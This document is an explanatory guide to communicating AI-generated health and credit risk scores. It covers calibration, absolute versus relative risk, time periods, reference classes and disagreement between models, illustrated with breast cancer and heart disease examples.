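# How to tell people their AI-generated risk scores

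## What a risk score says about one person

An AI risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a stated event is to happen to one named person within a stated time. Lenders and heart specialists have used statistical risk scores for decades, and machine learning can now produce them from new kinds of data, such as an X-ray image or a whole medical history. For example, software reads a mammogram and estimates a woman's chance of breast cancer within five years. A lender's model estimates the chance that an applicant will fall three months behind on repayments within two years. A court's software estimates the chance that police will rearrest a defendant within a set period.

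Doctors, lenders and judges used to read the score, while the person being scored usually learned only the decision. In medicine, the score now often reaches the patient. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston has begun giving women a five-year breast cancer risk score from software called Clairity Breast, and women can ask for one at a routine mammogram, according to *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Someone has to write the sentence that explains the score, and many of the obvious wordings are misleading.

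### From a model's output to a sentence

Clairity Breast is a convenient example of the steps because the Radiological Society of North America published some of the details in a press release, *AI Tops Density in Predicting Breast Cancer Risk* (2025). The developers trained the model on 421,499 mammograms from 27 facilities, some from women who developed cancer over the following five years and some from women who did not. A model trained this way gives each new image a raw output, a number that is higher the more the image resembles those of women who went on to have cancer. The raw output can rank women by risk, but it is not yet a probability of developing cancer.

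To convert a raw output into a probability, the developers need a separate set of mammograms with known outcomes. Suppose 1,000 women in that set have nearly the same raw output, and 20 were diagnosed within five years. The developers can then translate that output as 2.0%. The goal is calibration, which means that predicted and observed frequencies agree. Among people who receive an estimate of 2%, about 2 in 100 should have the event.

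Reports also differ in how they present the result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software as a medical device, and its order authorising Clairity's product lets this type of device give a numeric probability, a risk category or both (FDA, 2025). For software that predicts long-term heart disease, FDA also accepts a score alone. According to the FDA review of ArteraAI Breast, the software computes a raw score, compares it with a single cut-off, and labels the patient "High" or "Low". The patient's report lists the score, the label and the five-year risk of distant metastasis (cancer spreading to distant parts of the body) that the company observed in its validation data.

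That last item makes clear, as most messages don't, that a risk figure is a frequency among other people whose outcomes are already known. For example, the FDA's order for the Clairity software defines the output as a "percentage probability" that a particular woman will develop breast cancer, or be diagnosed with it, within five years of her mammogram. That sounds like a fact about her alone, but she will either develop the disease in that time or she won't. We can check the estimate only by looking at how often cancer appeared among women who received the same one.

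### One result, several statements

A clinic's software might give a 50-year-old man a 6 in 100 chance of developing type 2 diabetes within ten years. The 6 in 100 is his absolute risk, the probability of the event itself. Ten years is the time horizon, the period the probability covers. The reference class is the group of people whose outcomes the figure describes, in this case perhaps men of his age with similar weight and blood results. About 6 of every 100 such men develop diabetes over the ten years, and about 94 do not.

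Now suppose the average risk for all men his age is 4 in 100. Dividing 6 by 4 gives a relative risk of 1.5, which is one group's risk divided by another's. If the software ranks him against 100 men his age, those men are the norm group, and if 80 of them have lower scores, he is at the 80th percentile. If the clinic calls any risk over 5 in 100 "raised", then 5 in 100 is the cut-off and "raised" is his category.

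| Form | What his letter might contain | What he would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk | "6 in 100 men like you develop diabetes within ten years" | What "like you" covers |
| Relative risk | "Your risk is 1.5 times the average" | Whose average, and how large it is |
| Percentile | "Your score is higher than 80% of men your age" | How common diabetes is among them |
| Category | "Your risk is raised" | Where the cut-off lies, and who chose it |

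Every row is true of the same man, but only the absolute risk shows how likely he is to get the disease, and he can't calculate it from any of the others. If the disease were a thousand times rarer, with 6 cases in 100,000 among men like him and 4 in 100,000 among men his age generally, his relative risk would still be 1.5 and he could still be at the 80th percentile.

The published Clairity results can also be presented as relative or absolute risks. Among women whom the model placed in its high-risk group, 5.9% (59 in 1,000) had cancer within five years, against 1.3% (13 in 1,000) in the average-risk group. The other 941 of every 1,000 women in the high-risk group had no cancer diagnosis in that period. RSNA led with the ratio, "more than a fourfold higher cancer incidence". That is the right figure for showing that the model separates women better than breast density does, which was the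 purpose of the press release. It is less suitable for a letter to one woman in the high-risk group. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013) pooled the evidence for designers of patient leaflets and decision tools in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*. They concluded that relative figures tend to make risks look larger, and that people understand them less well than absolute ones.

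The time period matters as much as the choice of form. If the man's risk stayed constant from year to year, his chance of developing diabetes over *t* years would be 1 − 0.94^(*t*/10), which gives about 3% over five years, 6% over ten and 17% over thirty. Real diabetes risk changes with age, so the true figures would differ, but a percentage given without a time period would still be ambiguous.

Two more invented people, a woman of 42 and a woman of 62, will recur from here on. Each has had a routine screening mammogram, and the AI model estimates that each has a 2.0% chance of breast cancer within five years. Both would be in the middle category if the clinic used the cut-offs in the RSNA analysis. The same estimate will turn out to mean different things for the two women.

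### Readers supply the missing group

Delphi-2M is a research model that estimates a person's risk of more than 1,200 conditions. Ewan Birney of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, quoted in CORDIS's *What comes next for your health, and when?*, compared its estimates to weather forecasts. We are used to hearing that there is a 70% chance of rain, he said, and health can have the same kind of forecast. The comparison is also apt in a way Birney probably did not intend, because people disagree about what event a chance of rain refers to.

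When meteorologists forecast a 20% chance of rain tomorrow, they mean that rain falls on 20% of days with exactly the same atmospheric conditions, as the cognitive psychologist Susan Joslyn explained in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009). Forecasts almost never specify this set of days, the reference class.

In 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). Each person chose the best and worst of three readings: it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. In New York, about two-thirds chose days, which is what meteorologists mean, as the best reading, and about a quarter chose time. In the four European cities,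 only a fifth to a third chose days. Time was the most popular reading there, and people in all four cities most often picked days as the worst.

Someone who takes a 30% chance of rain to mean that it will rain for 30% of the day, or over 30% of the region, believes that it will certainly rain. They miss the uncertainty that the forecaster meant to convey, and have no reason to notice. When asked to explain the forecast in their own words, people also took the 30% to refer to other groups. Several in New York and Berlin thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, and one Berliner pictured a sky of 100 clouds, 30 of them black.

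Familiarity with rain probabilities did not solve this problem. People in Amsterdam had been hearing them since 1975, but they did no better than people in cities where the mass media hardly used them. People who had lived more of their lives with such forecasts were only slightly more likely to choose the days reading (a correlation of 0.2). Official explanations sometimes added to the confusion. The Dutch weather service's website explained its percentages partly as the forecaster's certainty and partly as the share of regions that would get wet.

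The misreadings, however, hardly changed what people said they would do. When Gigerenzer and colleagues asked at what chance of rain people would take an umbrella on an hour-long errand, the average answer was 55.9% among those who chose the "days" reading of the forecast, 53.5% for "time" and 50.6% for "region". Taking an umbrella is a minor precaution compared with having a biopsy, so the result may not apply to medicine.

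The problem may also be smaller than it appears. In *Not as gloomy as we thought*, the psychologists Marie Juanchich and Miroslav Sirota argued that the wording of the answers had pushed people away from the correct one. "Days like tomorrow" is hard to picture, and people may take that difficulty as a sign that the answer is wrong. When Juanchich and Sirota reworded the answer to refer to the set of forecasts a computer produces for tomorrow, more people picked it. They also pointed to an earlier American survey in which 29% chose the days reading in one version of the question and 19% in another. The exact share of people who misread a rain forecast therefore deserves little weight. It is much harder to dispute that a bare percentage leaves room for several readings, because people volunteered the odd ones unprompted.

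It is not settled how to keep people from misreading a 30% chance of rain. Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed adding a sentence to the forecast saying that the percentage does not refer to how long, where or how much it rains, and means that in 3 out of 10 such forecasts at least a trace of rain falls the next day. Juanchich and Sirota (2016), in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, tested the general idea of naming the reference class on 1,337 people in Britain and the United States, most of whom misread the forecast. It helped only when the forecast also made clear which area it covered.

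This fits an older disagreement about what a chance of rain means. In 1980 the meteorologist Allan Murphy and colleagues questioned 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, and concluded that people understood the probability well enough but were confused about the event. Most thought the forecast meant rain somewhere in the area, when it meant rain at any given point. Murphy had also argued, with Robert Winkler, that a forecast concerns one unique day, and that a forecaster who gives a 30% chance would be indifferent between three dollars for certain and ten dollars if it rains. Gigerenzer's side replied that, whatever a forecaster has in mind, checking the accuracy of forecasts requires counting how often it rains over a class of days. A risk score has both problems, so the reader needs to know what event the percentage is about (a diagnosis, not a death or an existing cancer) and in what group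 of people it happens that often.

Patients can misunderstand a medical risk in the same way people misunderstand a rain forecast. A psychiatrist used to tell patients starting Prozac, the antidepressant fluoxetine, that they had a 30 to 50% chance of developing a sexual problem, and many became anxious. Later the psychiatrist told them instead that out of every ten patients who take the drug, three to five have a sexual problem. Patients seemed more at ease, so the psychiatrist asked what they had understood before. Many had thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters, when the figure meant the share of patients who develop a problem.

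This is one doctor's recollection, but Gigerenzer and Galesic, in *Why do single event probabilities confuse patients?*, followed it up with 190 people in Berlin. Among those aged 18 to 35, roughly three in four thought the statement was about patients, and fewer than one in ten thought it was about their own encounters. Among those aged 60 to 77, only about a third chose patients and another third chose encounters. Gigerenzer and Galesic report that skill with numbers made almost no difference. That is fair for the older group, but in the younger group 78% of the more numerate and 65% of the less numerate chose patients, a notable gap even in a sample this small. Age mattered far more, and older people receive most medical risk scores.

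The same confusion has turned up with a machine-learning score. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) showed 15 people a display of diabetes risk and asked what the numbers meant. Several could not tell whether the percentage was the chance of having diabetes now or of getting it later. One wondered whether it covered ten years or a lifetime. The participants were friends, relatives and classmates of the researchers, mostly with technical backgrounds, and they were looking at sample data. The study therefore cannot show how common these misreadings are, though a less technical group would probably have made at least as many.

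So a letter to either of the two women that contains only "your risk of breast cancer is 2.0%" leaves her to guess the event, group and period the number refers to. If the model is well calibrated, the letter could instead say, "Of 100 women whose mammograms give this result, about 2 will be diagnosed with breast cancer in the next five years, and about 98 will not." Trevena and colleagues criticize "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" for the same reason. They note that a reader could easily take it for a lifetime risk, when the intended meaning was 10% of people with pre-diabetes every year.

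### What the message is for

A message can aim to help people understand, to reassure or alarm them, or to change their behaviour, and writers often confuse these aims. In a chapter of FDA's *Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011), the health researcher Noel Brewer divides the goals a little differently, into sharing information, changing beliefs and changing behaviour. Brewer thinks little of only sharing information, which is roughly what the leaflet in a box of pills does. Changing beliefs is the right goal when no single course of action suits everyone, as with treatment for men who have a raised result on a prostate test. Changing behaviour makes sense only when the best action is known, as with cervical screening.

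For risk scores, it helps to split Brewer's middle goal into knowing the risk and feeling at risk, because either can change without the other. The psychiatrist's new wording happened to improve both. A letter that gives only "four times the risk" may frighten a woman into paying attention without telling her whether the risk is 6 in 100 or 6 in 10,000. The FDA lists the opposite failure among the dangers of AI breast scores, in which patients take a low risk to be negligible and then miss standard screening.

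Each aim also needs its own test. A researcher can test understanding by asking readers what the number means, and reassurance or alarm by asking how worried they are. Testing behaviour requires counting the appointments people actually keep. Success on one test is weak evidence of success on the others. According to Brewer's summary of the research on behaviour, warnings alone have little effect, and laws, taxes and defaults have usually done more. Similarly, the systematic review *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (2025) found far stronger evidence that number formats change perceptions than that they change what people do or intend to do.

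A format should therefore be judged first by whether people understand the score. A writer who picks the wording that produces the most worry, or the most appointments, makes the decision for the scored person, and for many scores nobody knows what the right decision is. A misreading can also look like success. If a patient books a scan because she wrongly thinks she has a 2% chance of having cancer today, she has done what the clinic hoped, but for a reason the clinic would want to correct.

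## Checking that the score can be given to a person as a number

A letter telling a woman that her risk is "about 2 in 100 over five years" is truthful only if the model is well calibrated for women like her, and somebody has to check that before writing the letter. They need to establish first which event the model predicts, then over what period, then in which population it has been tested, and finally whether its predictions matched the outcomes there. The last check is impossible without clear answers to the first three.

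### Event, period and population

Doctors in the UK widely use a model called QRISK3, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (*Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, 2017) built it from the records of 7.89 million patients at 981 general practices in England and tested it on 2.67 million patients at 328 others. All were aged 25 to 84, and none had cardiovascular disease or a prescription for statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) at the start. QRISK3 counts coronary heart disease, strokes caused by a blocked artery, and transient ischaemic attacks (often called mini-strokes) as cardiovascular disease, so a letter that reports a score of 10% as "a 10% chance of a heart attack" names the wrong event. A woman of 88, or a man already on statins, has no valid QRISK3 score, even if a calculator gives them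 a number.

Some official-looking scores don't specify a clear time period. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) quotes a typical output from software that experts can use when testifying on whether to commit someone to psychiatric care. It gives a likelihood of 20 to 32% that the person will commit a violent act "in the next several months". That could mean three months or nine, so nobody can check whether the estimate is right.

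The population can also change after a model is trained. One public calculator estimates a couple's chance of having a baby through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), using British data from 1999 to 2008. *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models* (Sivaprasad and Reiter, 2024) examines comments from 44 people who used it between 2021 and 2023, 37 of them patients. The most common question was whether the prediction still applied to a patient with some characteristic that the calculator left out. It leaves out weight and smoking, for instance, and both affect fertility. Old data need not rule a model out, because the date of the latest test is more informative than the date of the training data. Another team later tested this model on more recent patients elsewhere.

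Someone without statistical training can at least ask whether anybody has assessed the model with a checklist such as *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which is for judging a prediction model's quality, risk of bias and applicability. The question is worth asking because reviewers rated 545 of 606 models for predicting the course of Covid-19 as being at high risk of bias (review cited in Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*).

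### Counting what happened

A hospital can check a breast cancer model's five-year risk scores without waiting five years by running the model on stored mammograms from six years ago and looking up what happened to the women. Suppose the model gives 1,000 of them a 2% risk. If the scores were accurate, about 20 of these women would have been diagnosed within five years, but the hospital finds 30, or 3%. It should therefore write "3 in 100" in its letter to the next woman who scores 2%.

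Part of the gap could be due to chance. If the true frequency were 2%, about one in fifty groups of 1,000 women would have 30 or more diagnoses. The best single estimate of the true frequency is 3%, but the count is consistent with anything from about 2.1% to 4.3%, a range that just excludes 2%. If the group had been only 100 women, with 2 diagnoses expected and 3 observed, the hospital would have learned almost nothing.

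The result also depends on how many women the hospital lost track of. If 200 of the 1,000 had moved away soon after their mammograms, the 30 diagnoses would have occurred among the 800 who stayed, a rate of 3.75%. Counting the missing women as healthy would understate the rate as 3%.

A correction that works at 2% may not work at other risk levels. Riley and colleagues show this with a model that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning within five years, tested on patients whose data were not used to develop it. The actual frequency was probably between 25% and 45% among patients with an estimate of 20%, and between 78% and 100% among those with an estimate of 80%. The model therefore badly underestimated risk for low-risk patients but may have been accurate for high-risk patients. After a result like this, the developers should adjust the model for the new population and check it again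 on fresh data.

Scores can also be well calibrated without separating people at higher risk from people at lower risk. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster in a place where it rains on half of all days. If the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every day, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Similarly, the hospital's 30 diagnoses might consist of 8 among 500 younger women and 22 among 500 older women, which would be rates of 1.6% and 4.4%. The hospital can repeat the count by age, but the estimates for smaller groups are less certain, and it still has to choose which group to use.

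### Equally accurate models, different numbers

Passing all of these checks still does not settle what one person's number should be. To see why, suppose there are 400 people, 100 in each of the four groups below, and two models that predict an invented disease. One model uses only family history and the other uses only smoking.

| Group of 100 people | Number who get the disease | Estimate from family history | Estimate from smoking |
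|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 4% | 4% |
| Family history only | 6 | 8% | 4% |
| Smoking only | 6 | 4% | 8% |
| Both | 10 | 8% | 8% |

Two models can both be perfectly calibrated and still give the same person different risks. For example, a family history model gives 8% to 200 people with a family history of a disease, of whom 16 get it, and 4% to 200 people without one, of whom 8 get it. A smoking model gives 8% to smokers and 4% to non-smokers, and is just as accurate. A non-smoker whose mother had the disease gets 8% from the first model and 4% from the second, and she can't use any overall measure of accuracy to decide which to believe.

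Real models disagree in this way. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many DNA variants. In *Evaluating Performance and Agreement of Coronary Heart Disease Polygenic Risk Scores* (2024), Abramowitz, Boulier and colleagues calculated 48 such scores for each of 171,095 American volunteers. They judged 46 of the scores practically equivalent at the population level. But 20% of the volunteers were in the top 5% of risk on at least one score and in the bottom 5% on at least one other. Agreement between the scores was 0.373, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Results were similar in two other groups of patients.

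The 20% figure needs some care because each of the dozens of scores gives a person another chance to land at either extreme. The standard for "equivalent" was also loose. Abramowitz and colleagues allowed differences of up to 0.02 on two measures of accuracy, and they tested each score in a model that already included age and sex, which predict heart disease well by themselves. *Population Performance and Individual Agreement of Coronary Artery Disease Polygenic Risk Scores*, a preprint of the study, also reports results for stricter margins. Agreement rose to 0.56 among the 19 scores within 0.01 and to 0.73 among the five within 0.005. Better scores agree more, but a patient could still get noticeably different results from two of the best.

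Percentiles also exaggerate the disagreement. On the weakest score in the preprint, the odds of heart disease at the 95th percentile are only about 1.4 times those at the 5th. On the strongest, they are about 3.5 times as high.

DNA scores differ partly because they use different variants. Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, gave nearly all their models the same inputs. They applied 19 prediction techniques to the records of 3.6 million patients in England to predict cardiovascular disease within ten years. All the models ranked patients about equally well. Given one patient who developed the disease and one who did not, each model gave the higher risk to the one who developed it about 87% of the time. But patients whose risk was about 10% on QRISK3 got anything from 2.9% to 9.2% from one random forest (a method that averages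 many decision trees) and 2.4% to 7.2% from a neural network. Of the 223,815 patients above 7.5% on QRISK3, 57.8% would have fallen below 7.5% with another model.

Not all of that disagreement is between equally good models. Many of the machine-learning models treated patients who had left their practice as if they had stayed healthy, the mistake described above with the 200 missing women, so their estimates were too low. A calibration check would have caught this. The episode is a better argument for checking calibration as well as ranking than for the view that individual estimates are arbitrary. Still, when Li and colleagues left out the patients who had been lost, the estimates changed in size but varied just as much between models.

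A person's score also depends on which patients happened to be in the training data. Riley and colleagues built the same kind of model twice to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, once from 40,830 patients and once from 500 of them. The model built from 500 patients gave one patient a 24% risk of death, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 58%. Training on more patients reduces this kind of variation.

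Training on more patients makes a person's risk estimate more stable, but the estimate still depends on how the model was built. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancerous and applied each one to the same 100 patients. They used 594 recipes, which differed in technique, in how tumours were measured and missing values handled, and in whether the training patients came from Leuven, Rome or Malmö. For each recipe, they drew 100 random training samples. With one fixed recipe, a patient's estimates typically spanned 22 percentage points when each model was trained on 400 patients, and 4 points when it was trained on 10,000. Across all the recipes, the span was still 39 points with 10,000 patients. If doctors operated whenever the risk was 10% or more,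 on average 11% of the models would have led to a different decision from the majority.

A span of 39 points is possible partly because 37% of these tumours were cancerous. Estimates around 2% have less room to vary. Some of the recipes also produced models that no careful hospital would adopt. But Barreñada and colleagues think they understated the uncertainty, partly because every model used the same six predictors.

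### Whether a person has a true risk

Data on outcomes can sometimes settle a disagreement between two models. In the invented example, 6 of the 100 people with only a family history got the disease, so 8% and 4% were both off for them, and a model that used both facts would give 6%. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) turns this into a general method and proves that when two models disagree substantially about many people, those people's outcomes can be used to improve at least one of the models. Repeating the process produces models that agree approximately about almost everyone. This still can't establish the correct probability for any individual, and the paper does not claim that it does. In the example, someone might next measure exercise, and the 6% could split into 3% and 9%.

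Dawid argues that this splitting has no obvious end. To estimate the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months, we could find men who match him on age, smoking, drinking and physical activity, and see what fraction die within a year. Dawid agrees that this is useful to know, but the answer depends on which characteristics we chose, and it leaves out other things we know about Sam. Adding more characteristics shrinks the matching group until only Sam is left, and he will either die that year or not. The frequency might settle on a stable value along the way, but there is little evidence that it would. Even for a tossed coin, someone who knew enough about the thumb, the table and the air might be able to predict the result, making the probability of heads 0 or 1.

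Dawid also argues that an individual's risk can be well defined relative to a body of information, although nobody can usually compute it. Suppose forecasts for individuals must match the observed frequency in every subgroup that the available information can pick out, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Two forecasters who have the same information and both meet this requirement must, in the long run, give almost identical numbers. If all we know about offenders is which of nine categories a violence scale puts them in, the right figure for each offender is the reoffending rate in that category. With more information the right figure changes, but the old one was not a mistake.

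*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) claims that the dependence on a reference class "is not actually a problem". If a probability belongs to a model's prediction, two models can give Sam different numbers without contradiction. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) accepts that each person has a risk, perhaps an unobservable one, and defines a group's risk as the average of its members' risks. The disagreement changes little for someone writing a letter, because the number of diagnoses doesn't reveal individual risks. If 30 of 1,000 women are diagnosed, each might have had a 3% risk, or half might have had 1% and half 5%.

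The writer can truthfully describe the frequency and where it came from. The sentence about 100 women whose mammograms give the same result can stay, with 2 changed to 3 to match the hospital's count. The letter can then add: "The estimate uses only your mammogram. It does not take your family history into account, and other methods may give a different figure." Riley and colleagues suggest two wordings, one about people "with the same characteristics as you" and one about people "with the same estimated risk as you". The second is safer, because the hospital counted among women with the same estimated risk, and nobody shares all of a woman's characteristics.

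A phrase such as "your personal risk" claims too much. Dawid discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, who carries a faulty BRCA1 gene and wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure appears to come from a genetic testing company's website, which put the risk for people with such mutations at "up to 87%" by age 70. Jolie's account gave the top of a range for a large group as her own risk and left out the age.

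### Number, range, category or no score

A writer can decide what to give by going through these steps in order.

1. If the event or the period is unclear, if the person is outside the population in which someone has tested the model, or if nobody has compared its estimates with outcomes there, give no score.
2. If the estimates do not match the outcomes, correct them and check again. If there are too few outcomes to correct each percentage but enough to know how often the event happens in a broad band, give the category together with that frequency.
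3. If the estimates do match, find out how uncertain this person's estimate is. If every plausible value would lead to the same advice, give one number.
4. If plausible values would lead to different advice, give a range and explain what could narrow it, such as another test. If the range covers almost everything, give no score.

Two of Riley and colleagues' examples show the difference between a usable estimate and a useless one. A calculator for patients with head injuries puts one invented patient's risk of death or severe disability within six months at 59%, with an interval of 48% to 69%. The risk is high anywhere in that interval, so 59% is usable. With an interval of 8% to 89%, the estimate would be too uncertain for the doctor and the family to act on.

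The same range can matter to one person and not to another. Riley and colleagues imagine a man with an estimated 0.5% risk of prostate cancer and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. At 85, with several other illnesses, he might reasonably decline a biopsy whether his risk is 0.1% or 10%. At 40, he might want more tests because his risk could be as high as 10%. They don't recommend giving patients a range by default, partly because it can confuse or worry them, but most members of the patient groups they consulted wanted to know how uncertain their own prediction was. A sensible compromise is to have the range ready and give it when it could affect the decision or when the patient asks.

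The range has to describe uncertainty about the frequency. If a card player wins 75% of the time, the chance of winning a single deal is 75%, even though the player will either win or lose it. Dawid makes this point against some psychologists who argued that the margin of error for a single deal runs from 12% to 99%, and who used the same reasoning against risk scores for offenders. Adding such an interval to a well-tested estimate wrongly makes it look almost worthless.

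Barreñada and colleagues mention an effective sample size of 10 as a possible minimum, below which a score would be withheld. An estimate at that minimum is about as certain as one calculated from 10 similar patients. This minimum seems far too low for rare events, because ten women with a 2% risk would most likely have no cancers.

Replacing a doubtful percentage with a category is often no more cautious. A patient near a cut-off can move from "high" to "average" because the hospital changed its software, as more than half of the high-risk patients did in the comparison by Li and colleagues. Abramowitz and colleagues found at best fair agreement on who was at high risk. A category also hides the uncertainty that a range would show. It is justified when somebody has counted outcomes in the whole category, and the letter should then include the count.

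Whatever form the score takes, the letter can include a sentence on how good the evidence is. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports some consensus among risk researchers that a probability is more informative and trustworthy when it comes with a judgement of how strong the knowledge behind it is. If the clinic the two women attend has checked 1,000 old mammograms and found about 20 cancers, with no marked difference between younger and older women, each letter can give the risk as 2 in 100 and mention the check. If the clinic has only the developer's results from other hospitals, each letter should mention that instead.

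## Choosing the group the probability refers to

A clinic that has checked its scores can truthfully write that about 2 in 100 women whose mammograms get a certain score develop breast cancer within five years. If it counted only the women with that score who are in their forties, or only those whose mothers had breast cancer, it would probably get a different percentage each time. The reference-class problem is that one person belongs to many groups with different event rates, and no rule of probability determines which rate to use for that person.

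### Why probability theory does not choose

In the nineteenth century, the English logician John Venn illustrated the problem with an invented man, John Smith, who is 30, lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men aged 30 live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. Smith belongs to all three groups, and all three figures can be correct. When one group lies inside another, Venn preferred the narrower one, provided it contained enough people to give a stable rate.

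Choosing the narrowest group does not help when the groups merely overlap. In another of Venn's examples, living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Smith is English and has tuberculosis, and neither group is narrower than the other. We might guess that his tuberculosis matters more than his being English, but that guess comes from medicine, not from the two percentages. We would need to know how often living in Madeira harms or benefits English people with tuberculosis, and the example has no such figure.

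Venn pointed out that an insurance company could charge by either figure and still come out right on average, as long as its English customers with tuberculosis didn't choose the description that got them the cheaper policy. Smith can't rely on that average, because he decides only once whether to go. Lenders and hospitals that use risk scores can likewise rely on averages across many people, but the person being scored can't.

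Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who took probabilities to be long-run frequencies, turned Venn's preference into the rule that we should use the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. This is a good working rule, but it doesn't specify how many people are needed to make a statistic reliable, or which group to use when two are equally narrow.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) retells a puzzle of this kind about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten attendees were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he did not pay is 99% if we count everyone at the rodeo, 10% if we count only Scouts and 33% if we count only Canadians. These particular numbers imply that Alfred paid, because otherwise the nine Scouts and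 two Canadians who paid would make 11 payers. If 11 people had paid in total, the figures would not determine whether he was one of them.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the main alternatives to treating probabilities as frequencies have a similar problem. If a probability measures how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, somebody has to choose the evidence. If it measures a physical tendency, somebody has to choose how to describe the situation that has the tendency. A theory that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief can avoid the choice by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but then it is hard to see why anyone should be guided by them. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes the related point that calling an individual's probability a degree of belief leaves open which facts should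 constrain the belief.

Hájek proposes that every probability is conditional, meaning that it is the probability of one thing given another. A man's risk can then be 8% given his age and sex and 12% given that he also smokes, without contradiction, because the two figures answer different questions. Hájek concedes that this does not settle which figure the man should act on. On his view, though, a percentage in a letter to the man is incomplete unless the letter also names the group it refers to.

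Machine learning does not remove the problem either. Roth and Tolbert describe training a model as a way of finding groups automatically. More hopefully, they argue that the problem need not build up across a population. The earlier paper on reconciling forecasts showed that two models that disagree about many people can be corrected against those people's outcomes. Roth and Tolbert estimate that outcomes for about 34,000 people would be enough to bring two models within 5 percentage points of each other for 95% of people.

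That is reassuring for a hospital predicting readmissions, which are common. It does little for the two women with mammogram scores, because estimates of 2% and 6% count as agreeing at that tolerance. By the same formula, guaranteeing agreement within half a percentage point would require more than 100 million outcomes.

### What a narrower group costs

A hypothetical 58-year-old man who smokes wants to know his chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years. His clinic has ten years of records on 10,000 men who were 58 when the records began.

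| Group | Men | Heart attacks or strokes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same age and sex | 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 7.5% to 8.5% |
| Same age and sex, and smoke | 1,500 | 180 | 12% | 10.5% to 13.7% |
| Also match on blood pressure, cholesterol, weight and family history | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 5.5% to 26% |

The 95% interval is roughly the range of true rates consistent with the count. The second group's rate is one and a half times the first's, and the intervals are far apart, so smoking clearly matters. The 8% is correct for men of 58 as a whole, but it averages smokers at 12% with non-smokers at about 7%. This man smokes, so if the clinic tells him 8%, it withholds something it knows about his risk.

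The third group resembles him most, but its 12.5% is the least useful figure in the table. One more or one fewer event would have moved it by 2.5 points. The interval contains 8%, 12% and 20%, so this count is no reason for the clinic to move away from 12%. Each added trait makes the group more like the man but leaves fewer men in it, so the estimate becomes more relevant and less precise.

A group shrinks quickly as more traits are used to define it. If each yes-or-no trait halves the group, eight traits reduce 10,000 men to about 40. The clinic would need around 1,050 men to estimate a rate of 12.5% to within about 2 percentage points.

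Even a small group can justify a different probability. If 16 of the 40 men had suffered a heart attack or stroke, the rate would have been 40%, with an interval from about 26% to 55%, and giving him a 12% risk would have been hard to defend. A reasonable rule of thumb is to use the narrower group's rate when its interval excludes the broader group's rate. This works only if the clinic chose the narrower group beforehand, because a clinic that searches through 20 small groups that do not really differ should expect about one to look different by chance.

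Statistical models partly get around the shortage of people. A simple model might assume that smoking multiplies the risk by the same factor whatever a man's blood pressure is. It can then learn about smoking from all 10,000 men and give an estimate even for someone who has no close match in the records. But if smoking multiplies the risk by a much larger factor in men with high blood pressure, the model's estimate for smokers in that group will be too low, and the records may contain too few of them for anyone to notice. With an AI model that reads images, it may be hard even to find out what the assumptions are.

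The best group to refer to in a letter about an AI risk score is usually people with about the same score, whom a clinic counts together in a calibration check. This group can be large even when no two members have the same traits, but they may have little in common besides their scores.

### Putting the group into the sentence

One of Trevena and colleagues' guiding principles is that a message should always define a relevant reference class over time. A writer can do this in four steps.

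The explanation of a risk score should name the group in words that let the reader check whether she belongs to it. For example, it could use "of 100 women whose mammograms give this result" instead of "of 100 patients," which is too vague for her to check.

A description of the group should mention only traits that the model used, or that somebody used when counting outcomes. If the software reads only the image, a letter to a 42-year-old woman should not begin "Of 100 women aged 42 with your family history". Those details would make the letter sound more careful, but it would be untrue because nobody has counted outcomes in that group.

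Next, the writer should compare ages and time periods. If the clinic counted outcomes among women aged 50 to 74, the count includes women like the 62-year-old but not the 42-year-old, even though both have a score of 2.0%. The number of years in the sentence must also match the number of years the clinic followed the women.

The last step is to check that the group has enough events, because the number of events matters more than the number of people. A group of 200 women with a 2% rate has about 4 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from roughly 0.8% to 5%. If there are too few events, the writer should drop the trait that changes the rate least and count the events again.

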